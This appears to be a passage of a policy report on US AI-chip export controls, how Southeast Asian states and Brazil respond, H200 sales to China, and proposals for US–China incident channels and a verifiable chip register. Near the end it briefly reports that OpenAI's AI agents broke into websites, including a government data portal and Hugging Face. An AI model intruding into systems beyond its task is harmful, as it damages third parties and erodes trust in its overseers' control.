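A helpful government can still have a serious diversion problem. Most of the Nvidia chips sold through Singapore go to other countries, so BIS had reason to want more information about them. Cooperation may still help a country after BIS's decision, because licence reviews will now consider how well a country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. If reviewers apply that criterion, companies in Singapore should get licences faster or more often than those in countries that help less. For now, an official in Bangkok could reasonably conclude that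 opening an investigation and signing a declaration do not keep a country off the list.

### Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

Malaysia said it would comply and asked the United States for information. On 1 December trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysia does not require a licence to import them. He wants a list of the importers so that customs officers can monitor whether anyone ships the chips out again. BIS will soon have most of that list for new shipments, because licence applications and monthly reports will include the information. If BIS does not share it, Malaysian officials will have to look for missing servers without knowing which ones arrived.

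Malaysia also plans to keep its own register of chips, but the United States will in effect decide what it covers. Operators will have to declare only chips under American controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, pointed out that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that companies which only rent out space and power may not know who uses the computers. He wants the government to set up a secure reporting channel first.

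In the worst case estimated by the bank CIMB, Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower. That case assumes six months of disruption at data centres and delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction. Some politicians also fear being drawn into a wider conflict. In a debate reported in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, one member of Parliament asked whether Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States, which has an article on alignment with American export controls, could force it to impose sanctions on China, its largest trading partner. The ministry had previously said that Malaysia would need to act only on matters of shared concern.

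Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, described her country as nonaligned and "a friend of the US", and said that its use of AI chips was lawful, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026). Ten days later she announced that ministries would agree on a common position, the government would strengthen enforcement, and officials would discuss licensing with Washington, according to JawaPos' *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026). She also urged data centres to find out who their customers are and what they use the computing power for. Indonesia has no dedicated export-control law, so its officials may struggle to punish a re-export even if they discover one.

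Reports conflict on how Indonesia has helped the FBI. Police confirmed on 17 November that the FBI had asked them to investigate suspected smuggling involving Megaspeed, but said they had not yet carried out any searches, according to The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026). A senior Indonesian official had told The Straits Times that police found empty server racks at the company's office. Until someone explains the contradiction, the report of empty racks is weak evidence that chips went missing.

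Thailand was the most accommodating in public. Ang reported that its vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was "prepared" for the rule, did not want to be a route for chips to China and would examine data centres more closely. But Thailand has not fully implemented its own export-control framework.

Brazil's government set up a task force under two ministers and stressed that the rule required authorisation for chip sales but did not ban them. Exame reported that the United States included Brazil because of its fast-growing data-centre industry and Huawei's cloud operations there, and did not accuse the country of deliberately diverting chips. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*, people close to the government said that it had not ruled out negotiating or contesting the rule, but acknowledged that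 the United States had broad control over the supply of chips.

### Selling H200s to China

The five countries are bearing these costs to keep computing power from China, while the United States has been approving sales of some of the same chips to China. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips there. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers each application individually if the seller meets several conditions:

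- Sales to China must not delay orders from customers in the United States or divert factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- The buyer must screen remote users.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.

President Trump had said in December 2025 that the US government would receive 25% of the proceeds.

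US officials approved nearly 900,000 chips for sale to China between December 2025 and May 2026, though approval does not prove delivery. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100. If all the approved chips were H200s and all of them arrived, they would provide China with over a third more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025 (660,000 H100-equivalents).

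The policy is especially awkward for hub states. BIS considers case by case whether an American exporter may send H200s to a company in Shenzhen, but it presumes refusal if that company's subsidiary in Singapore wants the same chips, or if a distributor in Singapore wants to re-export H200s to China. The distributor would therefore almost certainly be refused permission for a sale that an American exporter might be allowed to make.

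BIS says it made the change to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and that the conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed America's. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued more broadly in 2025 that selling China older American chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology and deny Huawei customers. On this view, selling H200s under licence is consistent with prosecuting chip smugglers, because a licensed sale has a known buyer and smugglers also supply newer chips that BIS would refuse to license.

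This is a coherent policy for the United States, but it gives partners a weaker reason to help. Malaysia receives none of the revenue and has no say in the threshold. If BIS later permits a more powerful chip, Malaysian officials may have spent months tracing servers that China can then buy openly. The benefit may also be smaller than promised. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow China's AI progress because the technology has outgrown a hardware-based approach. Park argues that Washington should acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies.

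### Who wrote the November rule?

Partners also have to guess how long a control will last. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule days before companies had to comply, so a government that had prepared a security commitment to raise its chip limit got nothing for its work. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule after about six weeks as part of a trade truce with China. The November rule came out just as Trump was leaving for China, and Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told CNA it could serve as a "fresh bargaining chip".

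BIS's announcement added to the doubt by saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that the administration was split over whether to issue the rule. Julian Gewirtz, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that the administration knows the Commerce Department has little credibility and was trying to show that the rule would last. But he said that Trump had spoken that morning about a disagreement over China between his Commerce and Treasury secretaries, and had seemed unaware of the new rule.

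This is a practical problem for Singapore. Teo discussed the rule with Kessler, whose agency, BIS, says that others wrote it. An assurance from BIS may be worth little if the Treasury or the White House disagrees.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have expanded its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. If a court struck down the rule because BIS had exceeded its powers, data centres in Malaysia might already have turned away customers to comply with it.

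### How allies limit their dependence

Some allies have kept licensing decisions at home by adopting controls similar to the American ones. In 2023 the United States claimed authority over certain chip-making machines that the Dutch company ASML sold to China. In September 2024 the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for them. The effect on China was similar, but ASML now applies to the Dutch government, which decides what information to share. Japan applied its 2023 equipment controls to exports worldwide and did not name China, which let it cooperate with Washington while presenting the policy as its own.

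The European Union has both resisted and accepted American terms. The AI Diffusion Rule gave ten member states almost unlimited access to chips and put limits on the other 17. The European Commission objected that this divided the EU's single market. In August 2025, however, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt technology-security requirements in line with those of the United States.

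Blocking laws offer a more confrontational option. An EU regulation from 1996 forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions and lets them sue for losses the sanctions cause. It covers only the laws in its annex, which mostly concern Cuba and Iran, so it doesn't affect chip controls. If the EU added chip controls, a German data centre could break European law by giving its supplier the customer information BIS expects. If it refused, it could lose its supply of Nvidia chips. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU extended the regulation to cover them, but the French oil company Total and many others left Iran anyway.

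Allies can also collect their own data. The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. These reports do not identify chips, but officials could compare them with a buyer's claims about where it had installed its servers. A government with such records can check an American accusation itself and offer its data in exchange for American files.

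### Sharing control

Partners could also ask for a share in running the system. One way is joint ownership of the data, so that no single government could open a shared file alone. A method called secret sharing splits the key to an encrypted file into pieces. Suppose the key is 7, and an administrator draws the line:

*y* = 7 + 2*x*

Washington receives the point (1, 9), Singapore (2, 11), and Kuala Lumpur (3, 13). Any two governments can draw the line through their points and find that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One government alone cannot, because lines in every direction pass through a single point. Real systems work in the same way but use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic. In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and other researchers discussed a related idea, in which a very large AI training run could start only if several parties approved it.

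Joint ownership would protect only the records that partners put into the shared file. The United States would still have its licence applications and could still ask Nvidia for sales data. A rotating chair would change even less. The Wassenaar Arrangement's chair changes every year, which gives smaller members some influence over the agenda, but a Malaysian chair of a chip-tracking body could not order BIS to release a file.

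The November rule does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips inside the United States, and McGuire expects their demand to move from Johor to Northern Virginia. Malaysia could fairly object that its data centres must check who owns their customers while those in Virginia are outside the rule. If American operators did the same checks and let an outside inspector confirm the results, Malaysia would know that its companies were not simply losing business to American ones.

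There is a precedent in nuclear inspections. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA, partly because countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. The resulting agreement, which took effect in 1980, lets the United States exclude sites with direct national security significance, and the agency has inspected only a few of the others. A similar arrangement for data centres would probably have large exceptions too, especially for those with military customers.

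A direct exchange would be easier to start. Malaysia could give BIS data on its data centres' power use and chip inventories, and BIS could give Malaysia the list of importers that Johari requested. Each side could withhold its next update if the other stopped sending its own.

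## Could rivals such as the United States and China share information?

Malaysia and the United States could trade chip data because each has records that the other wants. China has no such reason to give its import records to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so any exchange between China and the United States would have to start with information about events that both want to prevent.

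| Event | What the United States wants | What China wants | What they might share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion of AI chips to China | To stop it | The computing power | Almost nothing |
| Theft of weights by a government | To identify and punish the thief | To avoid blame, if it is a suspect | Accusations and denials |
| Theft of weights by criminals or terrorists | To contain the damage | To contain the damage | What the model can do |
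| An AI system breaking into the other country's networks by accident | To avoid retaliation | To avoid retaliation | When it happened, what it hit and whether it has stopped |

Chinese customs officers sometimes stop smuggled chips. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that China had stepped up checks on Nvidia chips at its ports, partly to steer companies towards domestic products. But BIS could use records of those seizures to blacklist more Chinese companies, so Beijing has good reason not to share them.

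Stolen weights are a more promising subject, though a warning could be risky. Suppose a criminal gang copies an unreleased model from a laboratory in California and stores it on a rented server in Hong Kong. If the United States asked China to freeze the account, Chinese officials would learn where to find the file. It would be safer to describe what the model can do. If it were good at breaking into banking software, China could protect its banks without seeing the weights. American officials would still have to be fairly sure that criminals had taken the file, because if they suspected Chinese government hackers, the hackers could learn from a warning that the theft had been noticed.

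The case for communication is clearest when an AI system causes an incident that looks like an attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that a similar intrusion was not deliberate.

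### The September agreement

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The system would cover incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI and said they took place under the existing trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

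Later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the Chinese foreign ministry's words. They also agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House described the outcome in similar terms.

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), asks who would decide whether a threat to national security was serious, and whether one side could set the threshold alone. It says China insists on reciprocity. If American officials alone set the threshold, they could demand explanations for Chinese incidents and keep quiet about comparable American ones.

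It is also unclear who would answer a call. Bessent leads the dialogue for the United States and Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China, but both are economic officials, and an intrusion into a power network would concern security agencies. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

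VOA, citing Reuters, reported that in mid-November the notification mechanism was still not operational and communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next dialogue would take place on 27 November. Neither government seems to have announced a result by early December.

Huxiu connects the agreement to an earlier near miss, citing a CNN report that American military analysts used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, and American forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst rejected the finding. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has said the episode led to the agreement. If the account is accurate, an incident channel might not have helped, because the Americans didn't know they were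 making a mistake. Quickly asking Beijing about the cargo could have helped, but only if the Americans had believed the answer.

### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

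China's account is more cautious. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that its foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations than that agreement, but neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A commander might satisfy the understanding by approving a whole operation and letting software choose each target.

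The leaders also promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. They announced no major breakthrough. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the November rule a few days earlier, but China's statement did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). The public record of the meeting does not mention tracing chips or reporting stolen weights.

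The American and Chinese armed forces have more experience of managing accidents together. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between ships and aircraft. Work on a memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow because American officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

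### China's position

China objects to the groups through which the United States shares information. The day after ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, Mao Ning said AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and divisions along ideological lines, VOA reported. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had already opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI.

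Chinese scholars make a more detailed complaint about American licensing. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) examines a draft BIS rule that would have reviewed chip purchases worldwide at different levels depending on their size. The US government withdrew the draft in March 2026. Relying on press reports, the Fudan scholars concluded that buyers would have had to disclose a data centre's purpose, its business model, the companies renting its computing power and even the design of their AI models. They call this largely one-way transparency, and argue that data centres in Europe or Southeast Asia would increasingly become American "enclaves".

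Part of this criticism also applies to the November rule, since BIS can demand customer information without having to give the host government anything in return. The word "enclave" is too strong, because an American inspector still needs the host government's permission to visit. The scholars were also writing about a draft that never took effect.

China makes similar demands of foreign companies. In October 2025 it announced that they would need Chinese licences for certain goods made abroad if rare earths from China accounted for at least 0.1% of the value. Officials would have reviewed case by case any use in advanced chips or in AI with potential military applications. A Chinese licensing officer could have asked who would use a chip made in Taiwan, which BIS also wants to know. China suspended the rule the following month as part of its trade truce with the United States. It has also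 suspended, until 27 January 2027, a near-total ban on exports to the United States of goods related to gallium, germanium and antimony, according to UA.News' *China extends suspension of export restrictions for the US until January 27* (2026).

China requires a licence to export some technology. In 2020 the government added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. Its order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus shows that it will also intervene after a company has moved to Singapore. Chinese officials therefore understand the American concern about technology leaving the country when a company changes owner, but each government sees the other's country as a likely destination for its own technology.

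China wants an international organisation open to all. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised access to AI for developing countries and coordination of rules, but did not include a system for tracing chips. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Without American participation, a world body would lack most of the sales records for the leading chips.

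### A neutral register of chips

Researchers have proposed systems in which the United States and China would both declare their AI chips and let others check the declarations. Most of these proposals are meant to enforce future limits on AI development, but parts of them could also help trace chips.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, published a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracked AI chips and limited the training of new models. The agreement would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary servers. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

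A more limited register could list the model and number of chips at each large data centre, the company responsible for them, and any chips that had arrived, moved or gone out of use since the last declaration. A neutral body could keep the serial numbers secret and send inspectors to a random sample of sites. The inspectors could detect replicas by checking that each chip can produce a signed response, as in location verification.

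Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If 1% of the declared chips were missing and they chose 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one gap would be:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

That holds whether a country has declared 100,000 chips or a million. But if only 0.1% were missing, the same sample would reveal a gap only about 26% of the time. In a declaration of a million chips, 0.1% is 1,000. If those are H100s, that is more than the November rule lets a Chinese company rent at a data centre abroad without a licence.

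Each government would also worry that the other had tampered with the testing equipment. In one method from arms-control research, inspectors bring two identical devices. The host picks one to take apart and the inspectors use the other, so anyone who had altered one device would have an even chance of being caught.

Sampling tests only what a country has declared. To look for undeclared chips, inspectors could start with factory output:

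1,000,000 made − 40,000 scrapped − 940,000 declared = 20,000 unaccounted for

A 1% error in the production figure, or 10,000 chips, could account for up to half of this gap. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese chip factories, because TSMC's records do not cover chips made by SMIC. Satellites can find very large data centres, but servers for 1,000 H100s need only about 1.25 megawatts, no more than many factories use. To find smaller sites, inspectors would depend more on whistleblowers, electricity records and intelligence.

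In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Lennart Heim and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches to such checks: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, including whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to defeat every approach in use. The researchers warn that many of the technologies still have to be built or stress-tested.

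Smuggled chips would be a political obstacle even if the technology worked. If China declared the chips that smugglers had brought in, it would confirm the violations, and the serial numbers could lead American investigators to the companies that supplied them. If China left them out, its first declaration would be false. A register would probably need an amnesty for chips that arrived before a certain date, which the US Congress would find hard to accept. The United States would also have reasons to withhold information, especially about chips used by its military and intelligence agencies.

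### What Washington and Moscow told each other

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged warnings while each had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other. They set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. They also agreed to report unidentified objects that their warning systems detected.

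In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which were staffed day and night and connected by a dedicated link. That year they also agreed to notify each other of every long-range ballistic missile launch at least 24 hours ahead, giving the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. The notices did not include information about how the missile worked.

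The centres later carried much more information under New START, a treaty that took effect in 2011. Each side declared its missiles, launchers and bombers twice a year, gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would continue to announce missile launches under the 1988 agreement. The treaty expired in February 2026.

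Launch notices probably survived that break because they take little effort and protect the sender as well as the recipient. Each side could also check them with its own satellites, so a false notice would have achieved little. New START required each side to let the other's officers onto its military bases, which was easier to refuse when relations broke down. A chip register would be more like New START, but with far more items to count. The treaty allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, while a register could cover millions of chips.

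China has had an agreement with Russia on launch notices since 2009, and the Pentagon said it received advance notice of China's test of a long-range missile over the Pacific in September 2024. The United States, China and Russia also agreed in Shenzhen to start a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Okaz's *البيت الأبيض*. However, a channel may go unused in a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

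A notice must also reach the people who are watching for an attack. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar operators. Similarly, if the US Treasury sent an AI warning to China's trade negotiators, it could fail to reach the engineers defending a power network.

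AI incidents are harder to report than missile launches because they aren't scheduled and satellites can't detect them. A government may not know that one has occurred. According to OpenAI's August 2026 incident report, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the 11–13 July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the target had been a Chinese power company, the US government might have been unable to tell China about the attack until a week after it ended.

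The 1971 agreement offers a way around this because it also covers what a country detects on its own warning systems. Under a similar rule for AI, China could report the intrusion and ask whether an American system was responsible. American officials could then give the laboratories the time of the intrusion and the internet addresses. The laboratories could search their logs and stop the agents without giving China the model's weights or their customers' names.
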